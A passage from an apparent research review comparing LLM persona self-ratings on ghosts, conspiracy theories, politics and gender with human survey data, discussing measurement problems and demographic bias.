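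Age and gender affect rigidity but not average stance. The age effect comes almost entirely from older adults, since young and middle-aged personas differ by only 0.03 points. The gender effect comes from gender-diverse personas, who rate themselves as less rigid than male and female personas do. Female personas exceed male ones by just 0.11 points, a gap too small to distinguish from chance, although the thesis describes female personas as the most rigid. Gender-diverse personas also vary less in stance than the others, which a test that compares only averages can't detect, and none of them chose 1.

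Personas that don't consume paranormal media are split between believers and disbelievers. Their average stance of 4.58 is the most misleading of the averages because it suggests that they are unsure about ghosts. Their standard deviation is 2.22. It would have been 2 if they had chosen all seven scores equally often, so their answers must lean towards the two ends of the scale.

Occasional consumers scored from 4 to 6 and frequent consumers from 4 to 7, so every fully specified persona that scored below 4 was a non-consumer. At least one persona at each level of religiosity scored 1, which means even a devout non-consumer could deny ghosts outright. Perhaps the model sometimes treats "non-consumer" as a secular person with no interest in ghosts and sometimes as a religious person who avoids such media on principle. One pilot supports this, since its religious personas often gave moral or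 cultural reasons for their viewing habits. Testing this explanation would require average scores for each combination of religiosity and media use, which the thesis doesn't report.

Non-consumers and frequent consumers are also both more rigid than occasional consumers, as the U-shaped pattern would predict.

Together, the four traits explain 48% of the variation in stance and 68% of the variation in rigidity. We can add their separate shares because every combination of traits appears equally often. Chance should contribute almost nothing at temperature 0, so the rest must come from particular combinations of traits and from differences among the five persona instructions. Heemskerk tested one trait at a time and so can't separate these two sources.

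### How the personas compare with people

The thesis contrasts its age results with *A Social Anthropology of Ghosts in Twenty-First-Century America* (Baker and Bader, 2014), whose national survey found ghost belief concentrated among younger Americans. The personas show no such tendency, but newer surveys don't clearly show it either. In YouGov's poll, 47% of people under 30 thought that ghosts definitely or probably exist, compared with 59% of those aged 45 to 64 and 42% of those over 65. *Paranormal Phenomena Met With Skepticism in U.S.* (Yi and Hogenboom-Jones, 2025) reports no meaningful age difference in a Gallup poll on eight paranormal ideas. The lack of an age trend in the model's ratings may fit current American opinion fairly well.

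The missing gender difference is harder to defend. In YouGov's poll, 61% of women and 41% of men thought that ghosts definitely or probably exist. On the thesis's scale, the poll answers average about 4.5 for women and 3.7 for men if "definitely exists" counts as 7, "probably exists" as 5, "not sure" as 4, "probably does not" as 3 and "definitely does not" as 1. This conversion is rough, but the gap of 0.8 points is six times the gap between female and male personas.

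Another expectation in the thesis was that gender-diverse people would report more belief, based partly on *Masculinity, Femininity, and Reported Paranormal Beliefs* (Silva, 2023), a survey of 2,504 Canadians. Silva found that cisgender men and women with atypical gender expression reported more belief in every paranormal phenomenon in the survey. The gender-diverse personas' average stance was about the same as the other personas', but Silva's finding is weak grounds for faulting them because it doesn't directly cover non-binary or transgender people.

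In the studies behind the thesis, paranormal belief peaks at moderate levels of religiosity. Baker and Draper (2010), in *Diverse Supernatural Portfolios*, found that believers in the paranormal tend to be moderately religious and don't insist that only one faith is true. Bader, Baker and Molle (2012), in *Countervailing Forces*, found that Italians with moderate religious participation had more paranormal beliefs than those with the lowest or highest. Sociologists explain this pattern with the theory of bounded affinity, which holds that people who reject the supernatural reject both ghosts and gods, while strict religions discourage supernatural beliefs outside their own teaching. Moderately religious people accept the supernatural and face fewer restrictions on what else to believe.

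The personas instead believe most in ghosts when they are devout. Heemskerk had not expected a curve, because the thesis measures religiosity differently from the earlier research and covers only belief in ghosts. This caution is reasonable, but in the conclusion Heemskerk still presents the lack of a curve as a contrast with real people.

The shape of the relationship between religiosity and belief also depends on the country. In *Marginalized, Secularized, and Popularized?*, Clark, Baker and Bader (2025) surveyed 2,100 people in the United Kingdom about beliefs they group as "magic and spirits", including hauntings. Belief rose with religiosity up to about the middle of the scale, then levelled off. They detected this bend by adding the square of religiosity to their regression, where a negative coefficient makes the line flatten or turn down. They argue that organised religion restricts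 these beliefs less in a secular country.

The personas are closer to this British pattern than to the American one, though their belief doesn't level off at the top. In the Gallup poll, 78% of Americans who attend services weekly or almost weekly were generally sceptical of the paranormal, compared with 57% of those who never attend. Church attendance isn't the same as devotion, and the poll covered more than ghosts. Still, the religious personas in the pilot all described themselves as Christian, and a devout Christian persona that is nearly certain ghosts exist looks like a poor model of a regular American churchgoer.

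The media trait is too broad for a close comparison. Heemskerk cites research by Geusens that links paranormal belief only to programmes that present their events as true, such as paranormal reality television. "Frequent paranormal media consumer" could also describe someone who watches fictional horror films.

None of these surveys included a question about how dogmatic respondents are about ghosts. Older personas may be more rigid because the model has learned a stereotype or because older people are in fact more set in their views. The thesis has no human scores that could show which explanation is correct.

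### The reasons the personas gave

One version of the prompt added a third field, in which the model explained its scores. Heemskerk read the single-indicator personas' explanations for recurring themes but didn't code them formally, and describes the results as exploratory. The model wrote each explanation after giving both scores, so the explanation may be an after-the-fact justification. The explanations show which reasons the model associates with a persona, but not how it arrived at the scores.

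The most common theme was scientific rationalism. When a persona had no clear connection to the supernatural, the model usually appealed to missing evidence or natural causes. It did this for "human", "average human", "female", "non-religious" and "paranormal media non-consumer", although none of these labels implies a scientific education. When answering as an occasional consumer of paranormal media, the model asked for "more convincing proof" without describing what would be convincing.

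Other labels brought out other kinds of reasons:

- Older personas cited long experience, as in "I've lived a long life and experienced some unexplainable events".
- Religious personas appealed to the afterlife, divine authority and scripture, and one held its beliefs "as absolute truth".
- Frequent consumers of paranormal media relied on accumulated anecdotes and the limits of science, and often remained open to other explanations.

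Believers of all kinds relied heavily on personal experience, and undecided personas often gave a lack of it as their reason for doubt. Hardly any personas except the religious or spiritual ones described belief in ghosts as part of a culture.

Only the gender-diverse persona connected its gender to its views on ghosts. It scored 4 on both scales and explained that living outside traditional categories had taught it to be "open to perspectives that may not fit within conventional norms". The male and female personas gave generic reasons that didn't mention gender. Heemskerk suggests that the training data may cover some identities in more depth, or that later training may limit how the model portrays them. Whatever the cause, linking gender to belief only when the gender is unusual could be a more telling sign of bias than the scores, because nothing in the question makes gender relevant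 for one group and irrelevant for the others.

It is less clear that the rationalist default misrepresents people. The generic human personas were neutral or mildly doubtful about ghosts, which isn't far from American opinion, though poll results vary with the question. In YouGov's poll, 51% said ghosts "definitely" or "probably" exist, but only 39% said they believed in ghosts when Gallup asked whether they believed, didn't believe or were unsure. The stronger evidence for a default is that the same scientific reasons appear under such different labels. Heemskerk couldn't tell whether these reasons come from the training data or from instructions that favour scientific reasoning. Safety training is another possible source, since Kim, Street and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs*, found that it lowered stated supernatural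 belief in three smaller models.

Some disbelieving personas used this scientific language to present themselves as rational judges of evidence, yet gave themselves high rigidity scores. Heemskerk calls this "dogmatic scepticism" and compares it to online communities where scepticism means dismissing a claim outright. On this view, the contradiction shows that the two-axis method succeeds in separating how a persona describes its belief from how firmly it holds that belief.

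However, the score and the explanation are both the model's descriptions, and neither shows how the persona would respond to new evidence. A persona might also choose 7 because it is certain rather than dogmatic. To distinguish the two, a researcher could ask what evidence would change the persona's mind, then present that evidence and ask again.

### Whether the rigidity score measures rigidity

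The ambiguous word "scepticism" is the most serious problem with the rigidity scale. Llama can't always have misread "strong scepticism" as firm disbelief, because its firm disbelievers would then mostly have scored 1 or 2. Few single-indicator personas scored that low, no fully specified persona scored 1, and the dogmatic sceptics scored high.

But even an occasional misreading could distort the results. In the example with three personas, lowering the disbeliever's rigidity by one point raised the correlation from zero to 0.33. The effect of religiosity is also open to doubt. Non-religious personas averaged 3.39, near "light scepticism", which could mean either an open mind or mild disbelief in ghosts. Part of the gap between them and devout personas may therefore be a difference in stance. The thesis discusses the two meanings of scepticism at length but doesn't consider how they affect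 its own scale. Better labels would run from "good evidence would change my mind" to "no evidence would change my mind".

Using one question for each axis makes such problems hard to detect. Researchers usually ask several questions about the same trait and check that the answers agree, often with a statistic called Cronbach's alpha. For k questions, alpha is k/(k − 1) × (1 − S/T), where S is the sum of the variances of the individual questions and T is the variance of the total score. The magic and spirits scale that Clark and colleagues used has five questions and an alpha of 0.88, which is high. With only one question, k − 1 is zero, so alpha can't be calculated.

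In surveys of people, extra questions help average out careless or random answers. A model at temperature 0 gives few random answers, but if it misunderstands the only question, the same mistake can affect every persona. More questions would make such a mistake easier to spot, but they wouldn't make self-ratings a good guide to behaviour. Contreras used 240 questionnaire items and still found a gap between the two.

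Earlier researchers had used refusals to answer as a sign of bias, but no persona in this study refused. Heemskerk suggests that the model may not treat ghosts as a sensitive subject, or that the JSON format may have discouraged refusals. Each field required a whole number, so a refusal would have broken the format. Repeating the study with an option to decline would show which explanation is right.

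The order of the fields may have affected the rigidity scores. The model generated its stance score first, so that number could have influenced the rigidity score, or the model could have simply repeated it. Asking for rigidity first in half the runs would test for this. Heemskerk also acknowledges that all the scores depend on a single wording of the belief question.

Finally, the significance tests treat the answers as independent. The thesis used five persona instructions to vary the answers, but five answers from one persona aren't equivalent to answers from five people. In the worst case, all five would be identical, and the study would effectively have 23 single-indicator answers and 108 fully specified ones. The confidence interval for the correlation between stance and rigidity would then run from about −0.07 to 0.67, which includes zero.

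The trait effects would hold up better. With 108 answers and the same eta squared, F for religiosity and rigidity would fall from 138 to about 27, which is still far beyond what chance would produce. For gender and rigidity, F would fall from 8.87 to 1.7, which is not significant. An analysis of all four traits together might still detect the gender effect, because it would remove the variation due to religiosity.

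Contreras had a similar problem, since many of the 25 models in that study belonged to the same families, and recalculated the results leaving out one family at a time. The ghost study could do the same with its personas to show whether a few of them, such as the archetypes chosen for their extreme scores, produce most of the link between stance and rigidity.

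## Self-ratings on conspiracy theories, politics and gender

Studies of conspiracy belief, politics and gender use many more questions than Heemskerk's ghost study and test several models instead of one. Their results differ on how much personas matter. The persona can account for about nine-tenths of the variation in answers to political questions, but it can make almost no difference on beliefs about gender diversity.

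### Conspiracy belief

The 126 statements in *Do Androids Dream of Unseen Puppeteers?* mostly express a general conspiratorial outlook, such as the idea that nothing happens by coincidence, that secret groups hold power or that the truth is hidden from the public. Others express mistrust of science or make claims about UFOs. The team drew the statements from four questionnaires for people, including many statements that were left out of the final versions. The largest source is a pool of 75 statements from which Brotherton, French and Pickering (2013) developed a 15-statement scale in *Measuring Belief in Conspiracy Theories*.

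Four open models, which anyone can download, rated each statement from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement). They were Google's Gemma 3, a version of Gemma 3 without its safeguards, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Mistral Small. The 160 personas came from profiles based on real people. Each was male or female, white or non-white, Republican or Democrat, and above or below the median for age and for wealth. There were five personas for each of the 32 combinations.

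Unlike Heemskerk's prompt, this one told the model to "predict how this individual would answer" rather than to answer as that individual. The no-persona prompt asked the model to "predict an answer" without saying whose. With that prompt, the models averaged 3.8 on hidden truths, 3.4 on coincidences and 2.2 on UFOs. These scores could be the models' own stated beliefs or their guesses about the public, so they are an ambiguous baseline.

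Adding a persona moved the answers towards 3, the neutral midpoint. This raised agreement with statements a model had rejected and lowered agreement with statements it had accepted. The shift was larger for rejected statements, so on average the personas raised agreement with conspiracy beliefs.

The scale may cause part of this, since a score of 1 can only go up. Another likely cause is that the profile gives the model too little information. If half the people who fit a profile would answer 1 and the other half 5, the guess with the smallest expected squared error is 3, although none of them would choose it. A neutral score can therefore reflect the model's uncertainty about the person's view rather than a neutral view. With the fully specified ghost personas, Llama's ratings instead went past the midpoint, from denial by default to an average of about 5.1 out of 7.

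The models predicted more conspiracy belief for personas that were older, poorer, non-white or Republican, and more moderate answers for women than for men. Much of this agrees with research on people, but on age, that research finds either more conspiracy belief among the young or no difference. The team suggests that the models may be reflecting older people's association with sharing misinformation online. All the group differences were small and reached significance partly because the study produced about 80,000 predictions.

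The models' explanations differed more obviously between personas. For older personas, they used words such as "retired" and "experience", much as Heemskerk's older personas cited their long lives. They mentioned family and religion more often for women, and military service and political ideology more often for men. Some of these words probably came from the profiles. "Critical thinking" is less likely to have come from them, yet the models associated it with young, wealthy and Democratic personas. That looks like a stereotype about who reasons well, which would not have been visible from the scores alone.

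To compare the models with people, the team used five statements and the average human scores from *Measuring Individual Differences in Generic Beliefs in Conspiracy Theories Across Cultures* (Bruder, Haffke and colleagues, 2013). They converted the human scores from a 0–10 scale to a 1–5 scale.

| Statement, paraphrased | People | Models with no persona |
|---|---|---|
| The public never hears about many important events | 4.10 | 3.9 |
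| Politicians usually hide their true motives | 4.05 | 3.9 |
| Government agencies closely monitor everyone | 2.56 | 3.0 |
| Secret organisations greatly influence politics | 3.62 | 3.0 |
| Secret activities often link events that seem unconnected | 2.88 | 3.8 |

The models' average over the five statements is close to the human average, at 3.52 compared with 3.44, because errors in opposite directions largely cancel out. The models scored 0.9 points too high on hidden links between events and 0.6 too low on secret organisations. Their average also equals that of another human sample. *Factors affecting conspiracy theory endorsement in paranoia* reports an average of 6.3 out of 10 for 1,640 people who took the questionnaire in English, which converts to 1 + 0.4 × 6.3 = 3.52.

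The people also answered on a scale from 0% ("certainly not") to 100% ("certain"), while the models rated how strongly they agreed. The models had no persona in this comparison, so it can't show whether their older or Republican personas resemble older people or Republicans.

### Open-mindedness as a second measure of rigidity

The conspiracy study included a questionnaire on actively open-minded thinking, that is, how willing people are to consider other opinions, take contrary evidence seriously and reflect on their own thinking. It is a second self-report measure of rigidity, with several questions instead of Heemskerk's one.

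The team gave the models lists of conspiratorial statements as a person's beliefs, then asked how far they agreed with other statements. Their agreement with further conspiratorial ideas averaged above 4.5 out of 5. Their agreement with the open-mindedness statements also rose slightly, whereas in studies of people, those who believe more in conspiracies tend to score lower on open-mindedness. The models' answers to a set of unrelated, oddball questions hardly changed, so they weren't simply agreeing with everything.

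The team suggests that the models may link open-mindedness with a taste for alternative explanations. If so, they are reproducing an image of conspiracy believers as people who question the official story, an image that such people's own answers to the questionnaire tend not to match.

In the ghost thesis, by contrast, personas with stronger beliefs rated themselves as more rigid. The two studies used different models and topics, but the difference could also come from models misreading the questions. Llama may have treated the rigidity scale as a measure of how strongly the persona believes, while the other models may have treated open-mindedness as openness to unusual ideas. Believers would then score higher on both scales, making them look closed-minded in one study and open-minded in the other. Giving both scales to the same personas would test this.

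### Political opinions

In *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) had seven open models take the Political Compass Test using 200,000 personas from PersonaHub. The test has 62 statements on subjects such as corporate regulation, the death penalty and religion in schools. It offers four answers, from strongly disagree to strongly agree, with no neutral option. The answers place each persona on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian, both running from −10 to 10.

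The team measured how much of this space a model reaches by dividing the space into M equal cells and counting the m cells that contained at least one persona. Coverage is m/M. They then repeated the test with a political label at the start of each description, changing "a young mother" to "a left leaning libertarian young mother" or "a right leaning authoritarian young mother". The table gives each model's coverage without a label and the average shift that each label caused. Negative numbers are shifts towards left or libertarian views.

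| Model | Coverage | Left-libertarian label: economic | Left-libertarian label: social | Right-authoritarian label: economic | Right-authoritarian label: social |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 26% | +0.68 | −1.25 | +1.42 | +2.66 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35% | −0.74 | −0.95 | +4.52 | +3.71 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 14% | +2.83 | −0.40 | +1.59 | +1.36 |
| Zephyr 7B | 17% | +1.12 | −1.09 | +1.82 | +1.83 |
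| Llama 3.1 70B | 49% | −1.02 | −1.90 | +4.67 | +7.18 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 46% | −0.90 | −1.89 | +5.20 | +6.87 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 37% | −1.77 | −2.35 | +5.55 | +6.88 |

The large models cover more of the space, but their personas aren't necessarily more evenly spread. A cell with one persona counts as much as a cell with thousands, and among 200,000 personas a few unusual ones can fill many cells. In every model, most personas without a label remained economically left-wing and socially libertarian. The average distance from the centre of the group was slightly smaller in Llama 3.1 70B (1.45) than in the 8B version (1.52). Unlike Xiao and colleagues' measure, coverage here involves no human answers, so it shows which positions a model can reach, whether or not anyone holds them.

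The right-authoritarian label moved every model in the intended direction on both axes, usually further than the left-libertarian label did. The left-libertarian label made every model more libertarian, but it moved three of the four small models to the right on economics. Qwen2.5 7B moved further right as a "left leaning libertarian" than as a "right leaning authoritarian".

The team at first suggested that small models can't handle the economic side of the label. A simpler possibility is that the models gave too much weight to "libertarian", which in American usage often implies support for free markets, and too little to "left leaning".

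The direction of a small model's shift may also depend on minor details of the set-up. *Mapping and Influencing the Political Ideology of Large Language Models using Synthetic Personas* (Bernardelle, Lunardi and colleagues, 2024) had tested the same four small models with the label "left libertarian". In that test, Mistral and Zephyr moved about two points to the left on economics, while Llama and Qwen barely moved.

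The main patterns are more robust. Unlabelled personas from a different collection produced broadly similar distributions. In a small check with 100 personas, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 also moved further under the right-authoritarian label.

A persona can affect political answers without a political label. Bernardelle and colleagues sorted the persona descriptions into 15 themes and found that personas connected with history leaned to the left of each model's average, while business personas leaned to the right. The differences came mostly from a few statements, such as whether land should be a commodity. Heemskerk's archetypes similarly suggest a view of ghosts without stating one, but Bernardelle's evidence is less clear because some PersonaHub descriptions do state a political view. A "socialist historian", for example, will lean left for reasons that have little to do with history.

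### Why the same kind of test can credit the persona or the model

In *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*, Bućan, Sočec and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the variation in political answers comes from the persona and how much from the choice of model. They wrote 12 personas, each a paragraph describing its beliefs, in moderate to extreme versions. Seven commercial models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, answered 70 questions as each persona and also with no persona. The team repeated the questioning ten times.

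The persona accounted for 88% of the variation on the economic axis and 93% on an axis from progress to tradition, while the model accounted for 2.5% and 0.7%. Differences in how each model responded to each persona accounted for another 8% and 5%, so the models differed more in how they responded to personas than in their average positions.

These shares depend heavily on how extreme the personas are. Suppose an answer is the sum of a model's usual position and a shift caused by the persona. If two models have usual positions of +0.5 and −0.5, the variance between them is 0.25. Two mild personas that shift answers by +0.5 and −0.5 add another 0.25, so the model and the persona each account for half the variance. If the personas instead cause shifts of +5 and −5, they add 25. The model's share then drops to 0.25/25.25, or about 1%, although the two models are as different as before.

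Bućan and colleagues acknowledge that the persona's share is large partly because they wrote the personas to span the political space. They argue that the model's small share is a real finding, since a model whose ratings didn't change with the persona would have stood out. They are right that no model was rigid. But strong personas shrink the model's share even when models differ, so a share under 3% doesn't show that the choice of model is unimportant.

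*Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) audited 26 models and got the opposite result. According to Bućan and colleagues, that study kept the persona fixed and varied the wording of the questions, and the model accounted for more than 90% of the variation. The two results don't conflict, because in each study most of the variation came from something the study varied a lot.

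### Whether models move more easily to the right

Bernardelle's results seem to show that models follow right-authoritarian instructions more readily than left-libertarian ones. Bućan and colleagues propose that the difference is mostly due to where the models start. All seven of their models began on the progressive side, and six also began on the economic left, so they had further to move to reach right-wing positions. On a scale of 0 to 100, the most extreme right-wing persona moved the models 52 points on average, and the most extreme left-wing one moved them 38. Yet the models finished closer to the left-wing target (7.9 points away) than to the right-wing one (11.5 points away).

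This explanation works less well for authority and liberty. The axis for attitudes to government runs from 0 (full authority) to 100 (full liberty), and the models started at about 56, which left 56 points of room toward authority and 44 toward liberty. The most authoritarian persona moved them 50 points, or 89% of the available room, while the most libertarian one moved them 29 points, or 67%. The starting position therefore explains only some of the asymmetry.

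A more strongly worded persona doesn't always produce a stronger response. On economics, five of the seven models gave less left-wing answers under the most radical left-wing persona than under the next milder one. The results don't show whether this comes from safety training, the questionnaire or the wording of the persona.

### Opinions the persona never mentioned

In a follow-up test, Bućan and colleagues wrote personas with an economic position and a view of government, but no view on tradition. The right-wing authoritarian persona still moved all seven models to the traditional side, while the other three left them on the progressive side. When personas combined economic and social views, the models matched familiar combinations, such as left-wing and progressive, more closely than unusual ones, such as left-wing and traditional.

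Some of this may come from the questionnaire, where one answer can count towards several axes. But *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) reports a similar problem with simulated survey respondents. The respondents' opinions on different issues are too closely linked, their parties are too far apart, and members of the same party are too alike.

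These unrequested opinions are a better sign of bias than the large shifts that the persona prompts called for. A model playing an authoritarian persona is following instructions when it gives authoritarian answers, but when it also expresses traditional values, it adds an association of its own, just as Llama did when it made every religious persona Christian in the ghost pilot. Real right-wing authoritarians may well be traditional too, so only human data can show whether the model exaggerates the link.

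### Beliefs about gender and sex diversity

In *R.U.Psycho?*, Schelb, Garcia and colleagues (2025) found that personas had almost no effect on models' answers about gender and sex diversity, a topic where one might expect a large effect. They gave GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B a questionnaire with scales for subjects such as upbringing, affirmation and attitudes to surgery. Each persona had only a title, "Ms." or "Mr.", and a surname associated with one of five ethnic groups. The team collected 5,750 answers from each model.

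White and male personas scored slightly higher than others on the uniformity scale in GPT-4o mini and Llama. No other differences between personas were significant. The models differed from one another much more, and Qwen gave significantly more conservative answers on three of the five scales.

Schelb and colleagues warn that more detailed personas might produce larger effects. A title and surname don't directly indicate a person's age, religion or politics, and the model may not connect the surname with an ethnic group. The result shows that this cue has little effect on these answers, but the models may still have stereotypes about what men, women or ethnic groups think of gender.

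The differences between models also need checking, because the same team found in another experiment that the order of the answers can affect scores. When they reversed the options in a depression questionnaire and corrected the scoring, the scores of GPT-4o mini and Llama fell far enough to change the severity category. Reversing the options in the gender questionnaire would show whether Qwen's scores remain conservative.

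### What the persona tells the model

The amount of information in the persona could explain much of the disagreement between these studies. This table orders the studies from the persona with the least information about the belief in question to the one with the most.

| Source | Information in the persona | Effect on the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Schelb and colleagues | Title and surname | Almost none |
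| *Do Androids Dream of Unseen Puppeteers?* | Profile including age, sex, race, wealth and party | A pull towards neutral, with small group differences |
| Bernardelle and colleagues, no label | Short description, often of a job or interest | A wide range of positions, but most of them left-libertarian |
| Bernardelle and colleagues, with label | The same description plus a political label | Average shifts of up to 7 points on a 20-point axis |
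| Bućan and colleagues | A paragraph of political beliefs | Average shifts of up to 52 points on a compass with 100-point axes |

This would also explain why neutral answers became more common in one study and almost disappeared in another. The middle of the scale is a safe guess when a persona gives only demographic details, but a paragraph of beliefs leaves little to guess. In the audit by Bućan and colleagues, 38% of answers were neutral without a persona, compared with fewer than 2% under the most extreme economic-left persona. In the conspiracy study, the same models' answers moved towards 3 with demographic profiles and rose above 4.5 with stated conspiracy beliefs.

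Prompt length is an unlikely explanation. Bućan and colleagues gave DeepSeek's model a persona about as long as the extreme ones but with no political content. This persona moved the answers by 4 points, compared with an average of 38 for the four extreme political personas.

The studies in the table also differ in their models, topics and answer scales, so the pattern is only a hypothesis. Testing it would require using all five kinds of persona on the same questionnaire. For measuring bias, the most informative personas are probably those in the middle of the table, such as a job or a demographic profile, because they can influence the model's answer without stating it.

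### What fixed choices leave out

When a model's answer is picked from a fixed list, a small change in probability can look large and a large one can go unnoticed. In the Political Compass study, a program allowed only four responses and always took the top-scoring one. In a simplified case where a model can only agree or disagree, a persona that raises the probability of agreement from 49% to 51% flips the answer. Raising it from 51% to 95% leaves the answer the same, although the change is 22 times as large. Recording the probabilities, as Zhou and colleagues do, avoids this problem.

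Removing the neutral option also makes a model state opinions it might not otherwise state. With no persona, Qwen3.6 Max Preview gave neutral answers to 82% of the questions in the audit, while Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite did so for only 6%. Without that option, a model like Qwen3.6 would have to take a side on most statements. Its position on the compass would then be the sum of many weak preferences, but would look as definite as that of a model that rarely stays neutral.

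The forced format could also hide refusals, though the evidence suggests it hides few. When Bućan and colleagues told DeepSeek's model that it could refuse any question, it refused in only 5 of 420 cases, even under extreme personas. Other models might refuse more often.

None of the political or gender questionnaires measures rigidity, so an extreme answer doesn't show that the persona would stick to it. To test this with the Political Compass Test, researchers could give the persona a counter-argument to a statement and then present the same statement again. This would be better than adding a self-rating of rigidity.

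Models may also have seen well-known questions during training. The Political Compass Test is widely available online, and so is the trolley problem, in which a person can divert a runaway trolley so that it kills fewer people. Schelb and colleagues asked 15 models about the trolley problem and about an equivalent story involving a plane. Qwen2.5 72B chose to act every time in the trolley version but only 46% of the time in the plane version. A persona's agreement with a familiar statement may likewise depend on its exact wording, so a study of belief should include statements written by the researchers.

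## Comparing personas with real members of the group

A difference between two personas isn't bias if the groups they represent differ in the same way. Finding bias in the beliefs a persona states therefore requires comparing them with answers from real members of the group. The ghost thesis includes no such answers, and the conspiracy study compared people only with models that had no persona.

Personas can differ from people in several ways. Suppose religious and non-religious people rate their belief in ghosts from 1 to 7. This table uses made-up numbers to illustrate the differences. The last column is eta squared, the share of the variation in answers that religion accounts for. For two groups of equal size, it is (g/2)² / ((g/2)² + s²), where g is the gap between the averages and s is the standard deviation within each group.

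| Invented data | Religious average | Non-religious average | Standard deviation in each group | Variation due to religion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 4.5 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 7% |
| Personas: wrong direction | 3.5 | 4.5 | 1.8 | 7% |
| Personas: exaggerated gap | 5.5 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 41% |
| Personas: too little variety | 4.5 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Personas: small gap, very little variety | 4.2 | 3.8 | 0.3 | 31% |

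The personas with too little variety have the right averages, but religion accounts for half of the variation in their answers. In the last row, the gap between the groups' averages is less than half its real size, yet religion still accounts for more than four times as much of the variation as it does among real people. A researcher who compared averages would conclude that this model understates the difference between the groups, but would reach the opposite conclusion using eta squared.

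Personas may also answer the way outsiders imagine a group's members would. Detecting this error requires a third set of answers, in which outsiders guess how members would respond. For example, if non-religious people's guesses about a religious person's answers average 5.5, the religious personas in the "exaggerated gap" row match those guesses rather than religious people's own answers.

### Whom a demographic profile helps

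In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) compared 23 open models with 971 people who had rated short texts on five-point scales. The people had rated Reddit comments for offensiveness, workplace emails for politeness and tweets for intimacy. Each text had about six ratings, and the data included each rater's gender, age, race and education. The models rated the same texts when given no profile, one trait or two traits, such as Black and female.

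The team compared the probabilities a model gave to the five options with the distribution of ratings from the matching group. They used the earth mover's distance, which multiplies the amount of probability that has to move to make the two distributions match by the number of steps it moves. They then divided the distance by 4, the length of the scale, and subtracted the result from 1 to get a similarity score from 0 to 1.

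Averages alone would miss some disagreements. Four men and four women gave one comment the same average rating, but the men all chose the second or third option, while the women's ratings ran from the lowest option to the highest. With a female profile, Llama 70B put 84% of its probability on "not offensive at all". The similarity score was 0.67 for the female profile and 0.91 for the male profile.

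With no profile, the models generally matched White and college-educated raters best. Adding a profile improved 10 of the 11 base models, which are trained only to continue text. Among the 12 instruction-tuned models, which are trained further to follow requests, a profile helped five, hurt five and left two unchanged, with an average effect close to zero.

That average combines improvements for some groups with declines for others. In the instruction-tuned models, profiles improved the match with White raters, men, and people with a high-school education or a college degree. They worsened it for Black and Asian raters, women, and people with graduate degrees. The match worsened most for Black raters, by 0.033. On offensiveness alone, it worsened by 0.074 for Black raters and by 0.087 for Black women. The latter is equivalent to moving about a third of the probability one step in the wrong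 direction. The team concludes that profiles help majority groups and hurt minorities, though the results for education don't fully fit that description.

To see which errors cause these losses, we can compare the gap between two personas with the gap between the real groups. The study reports how far each group's average rating is from the average of all raters, and how far each profile moves the models' ratings. We calculated the gaps below by subtracting one group's figure from another's. They are on a scale from 0 to 1, and the model results are for the instruction-tuned models.

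| Groups | Task | Gap between people | Gap between personas | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black minus White | Offensiveness | +0.070 | +0.106 | Exaggerated by half |
| | Politeness | +0.029 | −0.048 | Wrong direction |
| | Intimacy | +0.043 | +0.047 | Almost none |
| Asian minus White | Offensiveness | +0.015 | +0.036 | Exaggerated |
| | Politeness | −0.026 | −0.022 | Almost none |
| | Intimacy | −0.030 | +0.018 | Wrong direction |
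| Women minus men | Offensiveness | −0.003 | +0.043 | Almost entirely invented |
| | Politeness | −0.004 | −0.011 | Small |
| | Intimacy | +0.029 | +0.014 | Half the real size |

These gaps are small and some may be noise, but the same pair of groups can produce different errors on different tasks. The result also depends on what each persona is compared with. Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that the Asian profile moves politeness ratings the wrong way, because it raises them although Asian raters are stricter than average. But the White profile raises them even more, so the gap between the two personas is close to the gap between real Asian and White raters.

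A persona can also bring a model's ratings closer to a group's without capturing how that group differs from others. The models' default politeness ratings averaged 0.38, below the human average of 0.58, so a profile could improve the match by simply raising them. Only 5 of 11 profiles moved the ratings in the direction in which the group differed from the average. The better match therefore came mostly from correcting the models' generally low ratings rather than from reflecting group differences.

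### Gaps that are too narrow or too wide

Wang, Shan and Ku (2026), in *Necessary for What?*, found that models mostly make groups look too alike. They used two American surveys covering economic inequality and national identity. They gave 11 open models up to 15 demographic facts about each respondent and eight of that person's survey answers, and had the models predict the rest. Where real groups differed by at least five percentage points, the typical gap in the models' answers was about a fifth of the real one.

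The models did much better on people's circumstances than on their attitudes. In the inequality survey, the median model reproduced 76% of group differences in matters such as savings and debts, but only 22% of differences in opinion. Models sometimes reversed the difference between two groups. Roman Catholics were 34 points more likely than atheists to say that the federal government isn't responsible for providing adequate retirement income, but seven of the models showed atheists as more likely to say so.

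The respondents' answers contained enough information to do better, since an ordinary regression using the same facts reproduced 77% of the differences in opinion. However, the regression had the advantage of being fitted to other people's answers to the same question.

To find out where the models' group differences came from, the team paired each respondent's answers with the profile of another person chosen at random and gave both to the models. Among real respondents, those with incomes above $100,000 were 45 percentage points more likely than those earning $30,000 to $50,000 to own investments outside a retirement account. The gap in the models' answers was 51 points when the team grouped them by the income in the prompt, but 2 points when it grouped them by the respondents' real incomes. The models' answers depended mostly on the stated income, not on what the respondent's other answers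 implied.

Other studies find wider gaps between groups of personas than between the real groups. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, tested four models on American attitudes and on values in 63 countries. They compared people and personas using eta squared, the share of variation in answers that a grouping accounts for. Political views accounted for about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but for as much as 67% in the models' answers. The gaps between groups were also two to four times as large in the models as in the real data. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, the gap between Democratic and Republican personas was 1.4 to 2.2 times the real one.

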